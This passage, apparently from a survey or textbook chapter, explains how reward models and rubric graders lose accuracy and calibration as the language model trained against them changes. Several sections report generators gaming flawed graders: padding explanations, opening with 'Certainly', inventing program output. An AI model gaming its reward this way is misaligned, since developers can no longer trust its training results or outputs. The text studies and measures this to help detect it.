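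The study also measured how often the final reward model agreed with a labeller about which of two summaries was better. Both summaries in each pair came from the same generator, so the reward model couldn't do well just by favouring the better generator's summaries. ROUGE, an older automatic measure, counts word overlap with a human-written summary.

| Generator that wrote both summaries | Reward model agrees with labeller | ROUGE agrees with labeller | Two labellers agree |
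|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | 70.8% | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| Supervised, 6.7 billion | 69.7% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| After reinforcement learning, 6.7 billion | 62.3% | 49.9% | 60.4% |

ROUGE fell from about 57% to 50%, which is chance level. The reward model lost seven or eight points but stayed well above chance. Unlike many critics, it had the advantage of training data that included more than 8,600 pairs written entirely by generators trained against its predecessor.

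The last column makes the reward model's fall harder to interpret. Labellers also agreed with each other about ten points less often on the trained generator's summaries, though the standard error of that difference is around six points. If a generator writes mostly good summaries, two of them will often be close in quality, which makes it harder for anyone to choose between them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward models for chatbots were similarly less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly. A developer who tracks a critic's agreement with people therefore also needs to know how often people agree with each other on outputs from the same checkpoints (saved versions of the generator).

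Labellers' standards can change too. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare the supervised generator's summaries with the human-written ones in most batches. They found little change in how often labellers preferred one to the other.

### Reading the critic's score beside a reference

Plotting the critic's average score and a human or reference score on the same outputs gives two curves. The distance between them is a poor guide to whether the critic is getting worse. The earlier formula for correcting a pass rate, rearranged, gives the pass rate of a critic that accepts a share $t$ of good texts and a share $f$ of bad ones, when a share $g$ of all texts is good:

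$$a=f+(t-f)\,g .$$

With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.3$, raising $g$, the true share of good texts, from 20% to 50% increases the pass rate from 42% to 60%. The gap between the pass rate and $g$ shrinks from 22 points to 10, although the critic's error rates stay the same. As long as $t$ and $f$ are fixed and $t$ is larger than $f$, the pass rate and $g$ must move in the same direction. So if the pass rate rises while $g$ falls, at least one error rate has changed.

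Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the direction of the curves in this way in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained generators using a rubric (a list of written criteria) for each prompt and a cheap language model that marked each criterion as met or not. Every 20 training steps, that grader and a stronger model from another company both marked the generators' responses to a separate set of prompts. The stronger model cost 20 times as much per token, which was too expensive for computing the training reward.

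On medical questions, the training grader's score and the stronger model's score both rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger model's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training grader's score continued up to 72%. On science questions, the stronger model's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap, because a fixed bias in either judge would shift its whole curve without changing the curve's shape. They acknowledge that the reference judge's own errors could still change as the generator changes.

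### A weak and a strong grader in the same training setup

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a critic's errors during training. The critic was again a language model applying a rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it marked as met. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. They trained it twice on each set, once with GPT-4o-mini as the critic and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and kept all other settings the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as reward.

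Before training, the researchers compared each grader's verdicts with the panel's majority verdicts on the starting model's responses. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B's matched on 92.1% in both domains.

During training, they evaluated the generator on 300 test prompts every 25 iterations and looked only at newly credited criteria, those that the grader credited at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected:

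$$E_t=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

The sum runs over every criterion $k$ of every test prompt, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight in its rubric. $N_k$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise. $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise.

| Grader and domain | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
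| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Repeating the medical run with generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave nearly the same rise in the exploitation rate, about 25 points. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations, the 7-billion-parameter generator trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept its gain.

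The grader agrees with the panel on 83% of criteria, but it is wrong about 39% of new credits at the first measurement. Much of the difference arises because most of the agreement is on criteria that both reject, which the exploitation rate excludes. GPT-4o-mini's false accepts made up 10.3% of all medical criteria, and its false rejects 6.8%. If the panel accepts 30% of the criteria, the grader credits $30-6.8+10.3=33.5\%$ of them, and 10.3 of those 33.5 points, or 31%, are wrong. The 30% is plausible because the study's figures imply that the panel's score never passed 40%. The same calculation gives 44% for GPT-4o-mini in science, and 15% and 17% for GPT-OSS-120B in the two domains.

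New credits also over-represent borderline cases. If the grader independently credits a criterion with probability $p$ at each checkpoint, the criterion counts as newly credited with probability $p(1-p)$. This is about 5% for a clear case with $p=0.95$ and 25% for a borderline case with $p=0.5$.

For these reasons, the exploitation rate would be well above zero even if the generator had stopped learning. Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the 15–28% rate under GPT-OSS-120B as exploitation that a stronger grader reduces but doesn't eliminate. Ordinary grading errors alone could produce rates of about that size, so the rise in the rate under GPT-4o-mini is much better evidence of exploitation than any single value.

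The error rate among new credits can rise even when the number of new errors stays the same. Suppose 20 wrong and 30 correct credits appear between two checkpoints, for a rate of 40%. If genuine progress then slows, so that only 11 correct credits appear alongside 20 wrong ones, the rate rises to 65%. Most of the growth in reward is now false, which is still what matters for deciding whether to continue training.

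The kinds of error hardly changed during training. The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36%, the grader credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them. In 35%, it treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. These proportions were similar for both graders, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors. A developer who had read the grader's mistakes on the starting model's responses would have seen the main types of error that became more frequent during training.

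Close agreement with the panel did not guarantee better answers, because the panel was applying the same rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, judges using the rubric preferred the trained generator's response on 85.8% of prompts, but the same three models preferred the starting model's response on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained generator's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, so the generator could gain little by leaving anything out.

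Each configuration had only one training run. The panel consists of models, and the researchers checked it against medical and science experts only on responses from older GPT-4 models, not on the trained generator's text.

### Why false accepts spread and false rejects disappear

Training affects the two kinds of error differently. Suppose half of a generator's outputs are good, and the critic wrongly accepts 2% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. Under the tilted distribution derived earlier, training multiplies the relative probability of every accepted text by the same factor. With $\beta=1/7$, this factor is about 1,100, which gives the following results.

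| | Before training | At the optimum |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good outputs | 50% | 98% |
| Agreement between critic and humans | 98% | 98% |
| False-accept rate (share of bad outputs accepted) | 2% | 96% |
| False-reject rate (share of good outputs rejected) | 2% | 0.002% |

The false rejects nearly vanish because the generator can write other good texts that the critic accepts. The bad texts that the critic catches nearly vanish too, so almost every bad text that remains is one it accepts. Training has done a great deal of good in this example, even though the false-accept rate is now 96%, because few bad texts remain. False accepts have risen only from 1% to 2% of all outputs. A developer should track both the false-accept rate and false accepts as a share of all outputs.

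Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly. The harm comes when a kind of text that the critic wrongly accepts is easier to learn than a correct answer, because that text can then make up far more than 2% of the generator's output.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding chosen faults to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. One faulty checker accepted answers close to the right number. Its false-accept rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the full reward, so the generator had nothing to learn from and its accuracy stalled. Another checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The generator learned to open with that word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but its accuracy also levelled off too low.

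A checker that accepted any response containing "python" did far more damage, although its initial false-accept rate was very low. The generator learned to write Python-like code and then make up the program's output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. When Egashira and colleagues instead made the checker reject correct answers in a common format, the generator learned to avoid that format. Training was slower but reached a similar result.

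*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) makes a more exact comparison. Its generator had to explain why a computer access policy allowed or blocked a request, citing which of ten features of the request mattered. The policies were small enough for a program to check all 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features had determined each decision. The true reward combined precision (the share of cited features that mattered) with recall (the share of a sufficient set of features that the explanation cited). The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter generator against seven kinds of faulty verifier and calculated the true reward of every output during training.

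One verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and the generator learned to pass that test by citing nearly everything. In one run its citations rose from 6.0 to 7.5 features per explanation, and in another from 5.1 to 8.6. In the first run the verifier's final score was 0.940 on held-out cases, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Generators trained on the exact reward reached 0.871 on average. A second verifier, which measured recall but not precision, also led the generator to cite too many features.

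An overstrict verifier, which scores good explanations too low, wastes some of the training signal, but the generator can't exploit it to get undeserved reward. One verifier was missing a rule of the policy and by the end of training scored explanations 0.31 to 0.38 too low, yet the generators trained on it did about as well as those trained on the exact reward. It still ranked most explanations in the right order, and the order provides most of the training signal.

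The researchers summarized the runs with a formula, $\text{damage}\approx\beta_\pm\,s\,u$. Damage is the true reward lost compared with exact training. The selection error $s$ is the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the sampled outputs received different rewards. The slope $\beta_\pm$ was 1.81 for overgenerous verifiers and 0.77 for overstrict ones. At $s=0.2$ and $u=0.5$, the formula gives a loss of about 0.18 for overgenerous verifiers and 0.08 for overstrict ones.

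Errors that make the verifier too strict still do damage. When the researchers randomly flipped whether each feature counted as cited, with probability 15%, the verifier's scores were too low on average and the generator did not pad its answers. Yet the true reward ended at 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs, about as bad as with the exploited verifier. Overgenerous scores aren't always harmful. A language model judge initially gave an average score of 0.884 when the true figure was 0.731, but it seldom scored the worse of two explanations higher, and training with it matched exact training in the single run that used it.

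The size of the effect is uncertain. The exploited verifier caused a loss in all ten further runs on different software, and in seven of them the loss was clearly larger than chance would explain. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The slope for overgenerous verifiers was again steeper, by a factor of 3.2 (95% interval 1.0 to 10.5).

### Random and systematic errors

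These results seem to conflict with claims that reinforcement learning tolerates very inaccurate verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and finds that most of the conflict disappears once random errors are separated from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is right. The chance of a systematic error also depends on some other feature of the prompt or response, such as a format or a keyword, which the generator can learn to produce or avoid.

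When errors are random, a good answer earns an average reward of $t$ and a bad one earns $f$, so the advantage of answering well is $t-f$ instead of 1. If $t-f$ is positive, the generator still learns to answer well, but more slowly. At zero it learns nothing from the rewards, and below zero it learns to answer badly. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions reduced $t-f$ to 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the flips.

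This tolerance varies widely. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, although $t-f$ was still 0.4. Elsewhere, flipping 10% of rewards individually, rather than flipping all the rewards for some questions, lowered scores by 3 to 5 points. With a fixed training budget or a KL penalty, slower learning can also produce a worse final generator.

A systematic false accept is most dangerous when the generator produces it often enough for training to reinforce it. Faults in software verifiers tend to be easy to find. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) reports small experiments with deliberately faulty checkers. On arithmetic, a random search through prepared answers hit a false accept within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. Some faults do little harm, however. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which incomplete unit tests raised the training reward without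 affecting held-out accuracy, and the share of false accepts didn't grow over 800 steps.

The timing is hard to predict. In another study in their review, generators learned to exploit six of eight biases planted in a judge, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that a coding model's initial rate of exploiting its tests did not determine when exploitation would take over. The onset varied substantially even between repeated runs of the same recipe, so one run without exploitation is weak evidence that the next will be free of it.

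Gupta and Joshi conclude that a verifier's error rates shift as the generator improves, and they recommend reporting both rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training. The evidence for this shift is stronger for learned critics than for checkers that have a reference answer, and for those checkers they call the shift a hypothesis. Of the 46 studies they reviewed that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model.

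Some critics stay more accurate than others as the generator changes. *VeriCUA* (2026) compared the verdicts of two judges, on agents that operate a computer through its screen, with those of a program that checked the actual outcome. During the agent's training, a judge trained for the task agreed with the program on 81.4% of verdicts, and a judge that was only prompted agreed on 77.8%. The trained judge's lead narrowed only slightly, from 4.2 points in the first half of the run to 3.2 in the second.

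### Cheap warning signs

Labels and strong reference judges are expensive, so developers also watch quantities they can calculate from the training run itself, usually the KL divergence from the starting model. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization* that a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. Within one training method, KL divergence also tracks over-optimization fairly consistently.

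KL divergence reveals little about which texts have become more common, though. In the earlier example, a divergence of 2.9 was enough for a rare type of text to take over half the output. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) likewise warns that small, well-targeted changes can alter a generator's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget, and advises against comparing different methods by their KL divergence. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although reinforcement learning had moved the generator further. More fundamentally, KL divergence measures distance from the starting generator, but the distance that matters is from the texts on which the critic is reliable. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a method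 that kept the generator near the critic's training data avoided over-optimization at KL divergences where an ordinary penalty had already failed.

Response length is even easier to measure, and it catches the familiar preference for long answers. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, responses became 4.1 times as long under the weak grader and 2.8 times as long under the strong one. A length check would have flagged both runs, without distinguishing the one with many grading errors from the one with few. It would have flagged neither run in the access-policy experiment, where the padded explanations cited more features while their average length fell, from 65 words to 57 in one run and from 68 to 58 in the other. Counting citations would have caught the problem, but only someone who already suspected it would have counted them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*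 (2026) makes the general point that such checks find known weaknesses one at a time.

The distribution of the critic's scores can change before quality does. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained generators in rounds, and each round's generator helped produce the next round's rubrics. For both model sizes tested, scores became polarized one round before performance collapsed. A related sign is identical scores for all the responses to a prompt. In the access-policy experiment, this happened in 51 to 75 of 150 steps with the exploited verifiers, compared with 11 and 24 steps with the exact reward. But a verifier that checked only the decision gave identical scores in 137 steps without being exploited, and on real policies that were easy to explain, even the exact reward did so in 85 steps. Uniformly high scores can mean that the generator has found a flaw, that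 the critic's test is too coarse or that the task is too easy.

A developer with access to the critic's internal representations can also look for outliers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far the generator's responses lie from the starting model's responses in the reward model's internal representations, and reports that outliers accompany reward hacking. This should work best when exploitation produces strange text. A flaw that already occurs in the starting model's responses and only becomes more common may not appear as an outlier.

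Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a measure that uses only the generator's own probabilities, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric into the generator's instructions, sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts and calculated how probable the generator found those responses with and without the rubric in view. The gap is the average of

$$\ell^{\text{prompt}}(y)-\ell^{\text{cond}}(y),$$

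where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of response $y$, given the prompt alone or the prompt plus the rubric. It is normally negative and approaches zero as the generator learns to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it.

Within each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak grader, the training score did not indicate when the panel's score had peaked, since it was still at or near its highest when training ended. For the medical runs with the weak grader, at three generator sizes, stopping at the gap's peak would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best. Stopping at the training score's peak would have given one between 0.45% and 1.81% below the best, which is also a small loss by this measure.

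The method needs written criteria, which a critic trained only on labels doesn't have. It also needs a generator that can already follow them. Here, when the starting model was shown the medical rubrics, the panel scored it higher than any trained version that wasn't shown them. The method also can't detect a fault in the rubric itself. With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of the medical run, but the panel's models, when judging without the rubric, preferred the starting model's answers to the trained generator's on most prompts.

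## Correcting the critic's confidence on model-written text

Many critics return a probability along with the verdict, and a change in the generator can make that probability wrong even when most verdicts are still correct. A developer who uses the probability as a reward, or sets an acceptance threshold on it, needs to know how far off it is on the current generator's text. Correcting the probability takes much less work than retraining the critic, because it only replaces each value with another, so that every 0.9 becomes, say, a 0.7. For the same reason, it can't fix every kind of error.

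### Measuring calibration

A critic is calibrated on a set of texts if

$$\Pr\big(z=1\mid p_\theta(x,y)=p\big)=p\quad\text{for every }p,$$

where $p_\theta(x,y)$ is again the critic's probability that a response is good and $z$ is the human label. Of 100 texts scored 0.8, about 80 should be good. The set of texts is part of the definition. As Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, point out, calibration isn't an intrinsic property of a judge, so a critic can have it on the test set and lose it on a generator's output.

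Few texts share exactly the same probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, therefore sort texts into bins by stated probability and compute the expected calibration error (ECE). For a critic's probability of "good" it is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\bar p_m-\bar z_m\big|,$$

where $n$ is the number of texts, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, $\bar p_m$ their average stated probability and $\bar z_m$ the share that are good. The Brier score needs no bins:

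$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(p_i-z_i)^2.$$

A perfect critic scores 0, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

The invented critic below uses only three probabilities, so each bin holds a single value.

| Stated probability | Texts | Good texts | Share good | Distance |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 300 | 15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 350 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

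Its ECE is $0.3\times0.05+0.2\times0.20+0.5\times0.20=0.155$, and its Brier score is 0.190.

A critic that ignores the text and always answers 0.425, the base rate of good texts in this set, has an ECE of zero because its answer matches that rate, yet it is useless for choosing among the texts. Its Brier score of 0.244 is worse than 0.190, which is the correct order. Afrin and Shihab treat ECE as a secondary measure for this reason.

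The Brier score can tell the two critics apart because it is the sum of two parts. When each bin holds a single stated value,

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}(\bar p_m-\bar z_m)^2+\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bar z_m(1-\bar z_m).$$

The first part is miscalibration, 0.029 in the example. The second part, 0.161, measures how mixed the good and bad texts are within each bin. Changing the number attached to a bin can remove the first part but can't change the second. For the constant guess, the second part makes up the entire 0.244.

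Another measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a random good text scores higher than a random bad one, with ties counting half. The critic in the table gets 0.81 and the constant guess gets 0.5.

Small samples distort ECE too. If a perfectly calibrated critic scored 100 texts spread evenly over ten bins, sampling noise alone would give it an ECE of about 0.1. An ECE from a few dozen labels is nearly meaningless. The result also depends on where the bins begin and end.

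Some miscalibration exists before the critic scores any generated text. Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident on held-out data from their own source. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one image classifier they studied, test error fell from 29% to 27% during part of training while the probabilities on test data got worse.

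### When only the base rate has changed

Bayes' rule gives an exact correction if the share of good texts has changed and nothing else has. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, state it for any number of classes. For two classes it is simplest in odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{g'/(1-g')}{g/(1-g)}.$$

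Here $p$ is the probability given by a critic trained on data where a share $g$ of texts was good, and $p'$ is the corrected probability for texts where the share is $g'$. Suppose half the training data was good, but only 10% of the generator's outputs are. A critic's probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The base odds are nine times lower for the generator's outputs (1 to 9) than for the training data (1 to 1), so the corrected odds are 1 to 1 and the corrected probability is 0.5. Similarly, 0.95 becomes 0.68. A text needs a critic's probability of 0.988 to have a corrected probability of 0.9.

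Results from coding agents suggest that the training base rate can strongly affect a critic's calibration. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained critics on agents' attempts to fix software problems, labeled by unit tests. They held the amount of training data fixed and varied the ratio of successes to failures. On attempts by a generator that solved about 52% of its tasks, the critic trained on two successes per failure had an ECE of 0.080, while the one trained on one success per eight failures had an ECE of 0.349. AUROC differed much less (0.805 and 0.778), as did the success rate when each critic picked the best of 32 attempts (62.0% and 60.2%). Base rates can't explain the whole effect, because a one-to-one ratio was closest to the generator's own rate but gave a worse ECE (0.132) than two to one.

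Like the earlier base-rate arithmetic, the formula assumes that the probability of a text given its label, $\Pr(x,y\mid z)$, does not change. Training against the critic breaks this assumption because it increases the proportion of bad texts that the critic scores highly.

One shortcut for estimating the new base rate without any labels relies heavily on this assumption. It starts from the old base rate, corrects every probability, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood this method maximises is concave, so it can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. It worked well on image classification once they had calibrated the classifier.

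On a generator that has drifted, the shortcut can fail completely. For example, a critic might score 95% of good texts and 5% of bad ones at 0.95, and all others at 0.05. On data that is half good, it is perfectly calibrated and half its scores are 0.95. Suppose training then leads the generator to write only bad texts, half of which the critic scores 0.95. The distribution of scores is unchanged, so the shortcut still estimates that 50% of the texts are good when none are. Afrin and Shihab proved more generally that, without assumptions about the new texts, no method that uses old labels and new unlabelled texts can guarantee calibration. Some pairs of situations are indistinguishable without labels, and any such method has an average calibration error of at least 0.25 in at least one of the two.

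### Fitting the correction on the generator's own outputs

The usual remedy is Platt scaling. It needs labelled outputs of the current generator and fits two numbers to them:

$$p'=\sigma(a\,s+b),\qquad s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The developer freezes the critic and chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise the same cross-entropy loss that trains a verifier. Raising $b$ raises every probability, and lowering it lowers them all. An $a$ below 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle. The base-rate correction is the special case $a=1$, with $b=-\log 9\approx-2.2$ when the base rate falls from 50% to 10%. Temperature scaling, a popular simpler method, fits only $a$ and leaves $b$ at zero.

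For the critic in the table, the best fit is $a\approx0.83$ and $b\approx-0.96$. It changes stated probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.06, 0.28 and 0.70. ECE on those texts falls from 0.155 to about 0.01, and the Brier score falls from 0.190 to 0.161, the minimum set by the score's second part. AUROC stays at 0.81. Under this fit, a text is more likely good than bad only if its stated probability is above about 0.76, so the developer can put a threshold there.

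A pairwise reward model needs this step even more, because its raw score has no fixed zero. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, applied $\sigma$ to a public reward model's raw scores and got 0.90 where only 47% of the answers were correct. For such a model, $s$ is the raw score, and the labels have to be on individual texts.

Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled texts and the texts in use come from one distribution, so a correction fitted on the critic's old held-out set addresses only its overconfidence on texts like those. Afrin and Shihab tested 1,176 transfers, in which they fitted a correction on one task and applied it to another. Thirteen language models judged answers on eight tasks, such as school mathematics and summarisation, and stated a probability that each answer was correct. The harm rate, their measure of how often a correction backfired,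 was 0.34 for Platt scaling fitted on the old task and 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new one.

The change in accuracy between tasks was a poor predictor of how badly a transfer went. The correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and 0.09 when a second generator wrote the answers. A developer can't infer from stable accuracy that the probabilities are still sound. Results for single transfers in this study are very noisy, with only 24 test items each, and fixed rules rather than people decided which answers were correct. The study also tested transfer between tasks rather than between generators.

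Temperature scaling can't correct the general shift in level that a new base rate produces, even if sixteen labels are enough to fit it. Alexandari and colleagues found that it left systematic bias and that adding a term like $b$ removed much of it. With very few labels, it is probably better to fit only $b$ for a critic and leave $a$ at 1. If the developer sampled texts by verdict, the fit must use the same weights as the agreement estimate. Otherwise, $b$ will reflect the base rate of the sample.

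### How reward models lose calibration

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) is an early attempt to measure calibration on unfamiliar text. The researchers took a small open reward model trained on English summary comparisons and machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the summary it scores higher.

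| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Unfamiliar posts did little damage, and unfamiliar summaries did much more. A new generator changes the responses, which is the worse case.

LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced random words in the summaries. With light damage, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell to match accuracy, and calibration was better than on clean text. Like the constant guess, a model that is right about half the time and about 50% confident is well calibrated but useless. The researchers don't claim that scrambled words represent any real shift. But a trained generator writes fluent text that resembles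 the critic's training data, so the overconfidence seen with light damage is the main concern.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) tracked the calibration of preference models (pairwise critics) from held-out comparisons into reinforcement learning. On the held-out comparisons, when one response scored $\Delta$ points higher than another, crowdworkers preferred it about $\sigma(\Delta)$ of the time. Calibration was very close for models trained only on helpfulness data, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The researchers concluded that they could trust the scores as rewards on familiar text, within the range of scores they had checked.

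To see what happened beyond that range, they split the comparison data in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained generators against one preference model and scored the outputs with both. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model supplying the reward gave higher average scores than the other. Larger preference models were more robust.

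This test needs no new labels, but agreement between the two critics is weak evidence of safety, as it was for critics trained with different seeds. Both halves came from the same crowdworkers judging the same language models, and the researchers warn that the two critics may share failures.

They also had crowdworkers compare versions of the generator saved during training. The preference model's scores predicted much larger gains than the crowdworkers reported. Part of the discrepancy arose because the scores came from conversations that other models had begun, while crowdworkers held whole conversations with the generator under test. Scoring the crowdworkers' conversations instead removed a significant share of the overestimate.

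Recalibration could not have fixed the remaining error, because the preference model was choosing the wrong responses. The researchers discarded the sizes of its scores, kept only which response it ranked higher, and recomputed the generators' ratings from those choices. The ratings changed little. If the scores had merely been too large, with the right response usually ranked higher, the new ratings should have come much closer to the human ones. The researchers attribute the wrong choices to a shortage of training data at high scores. On held-out pairs, a later preference model was 74% accurate for the original generators' text, 70% for text selected by best-of-n and 67% for text from trained generators, although two good responses are also harder to tell apart.

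A critic that is well calibrated for one generator can be miscalibrated for another. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used five reward models to score many chatbots' answers to 805 questions, then compared the chatbots' average scores with their ratings from human votes on Chatbot Arena. Scores mostly rose with ratings, but some chatbots scored far above their rating. The worst case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model whose answers sometimes outscored those of much stronger models. The overvalued chatbots had all been trained with preference optimisation, which is similar to training a generator against a critic.

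Their correction adds a constant $\Delta$ to the overvalued chatbot's scores, chosen so that its average predicted win rate against a reference chatbot equals the rate implied by human votes:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma\big(s_i^O+\Delta-s_i^R\big)\approx P(O\text{ beats }R).$$

The superscripts mark the overvalued chatbot $O$ and the reference $R$. On its own, this offset would not change how a critic ranks responses from a single generator, because it adds the same amount to every score. But Zhu and colleagues used the shifted scores to relabel pairs of responses, then fine-tuned the reward models on the new labels. For the reward model with the largest mismatch, accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.9% on the chat questions of RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between responses. Fine-tuning on the same pairs without the offset gave 68.9%.

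The correction may have gone too far in places. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in preferred responses as in rejected ones before the correction, but only 0.6 times as often after it. This reversal resembles the behaviour of the newer reward models that had learned to penalise length. A single offset is also crude, because the mismatch was much larger on factual questions than on mathematics. Fitting a separate offset for each category improved the reward model further.

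### Calibration during a training run

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses their size. Shum and colleagues compared two early critics that were about equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving a coding agent's success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as training rewards, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse. The failed critic's ECE was about three times as high, but its AUROC was also 0.095 lower, so we can't tell from this comparison which fault caused the collapse. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, ECE barely predicted the outcome of training, which is a reason not to attribute the collapse entirely to calibration.

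Agnihotri and Kapoor measured a critic's calibration throughout a training run. Their employer, FuturixAI, built the critic, a 26-billion-parameter model that outputs probabilities over the options of a multiple-choice question without writing any text. They asked it whether an answer's final result was correct, presented the two options in both orders and averaged the probabilities. Then they fitted Platt scaling on 1,024 mathematics answers from four other language models and froze its two parameters.

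The generator was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In each of 100 steps it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, for 25,600 outputs per run. A program checked every output against an answer key, which gave the researchers a correctness label for every text the critic scored. In the runs with a learned critic, this check did not affect the reward. For comparison, the researchers repeated the run with a conventional judge built on the same underlying language model, which took its probability from the model's next-word prediction. The judge got the same prompt and its own Platt fit on the same answers.

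| On the generator's outputs | FuturixAI's critic | Conventional judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

The last row gives the range over the run. The critic was slightly underconfident throughout, and the gap between its reward and actual correctness did not grow as the generator changed. The generator's accuracy on a held-out set rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with rewards from the answer key gave 76.9%, and training with random rewards gave 72.8%. The generator's answers became longer, but this also happened with answer-key rewards, so the added length probably did not come from exploiting the critic.

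Halving the calibration error did not clearly produce a better generator. The generator trained with the conventional judge reached 75.5%, and the difference of 1.3 points is within the noise. One reason is that the training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the eight answers to each problem, so a critic that undervalues all eight by the same amount does no harm. Another is that in 57% of the groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong, which left almost nothing to learn from either critic.

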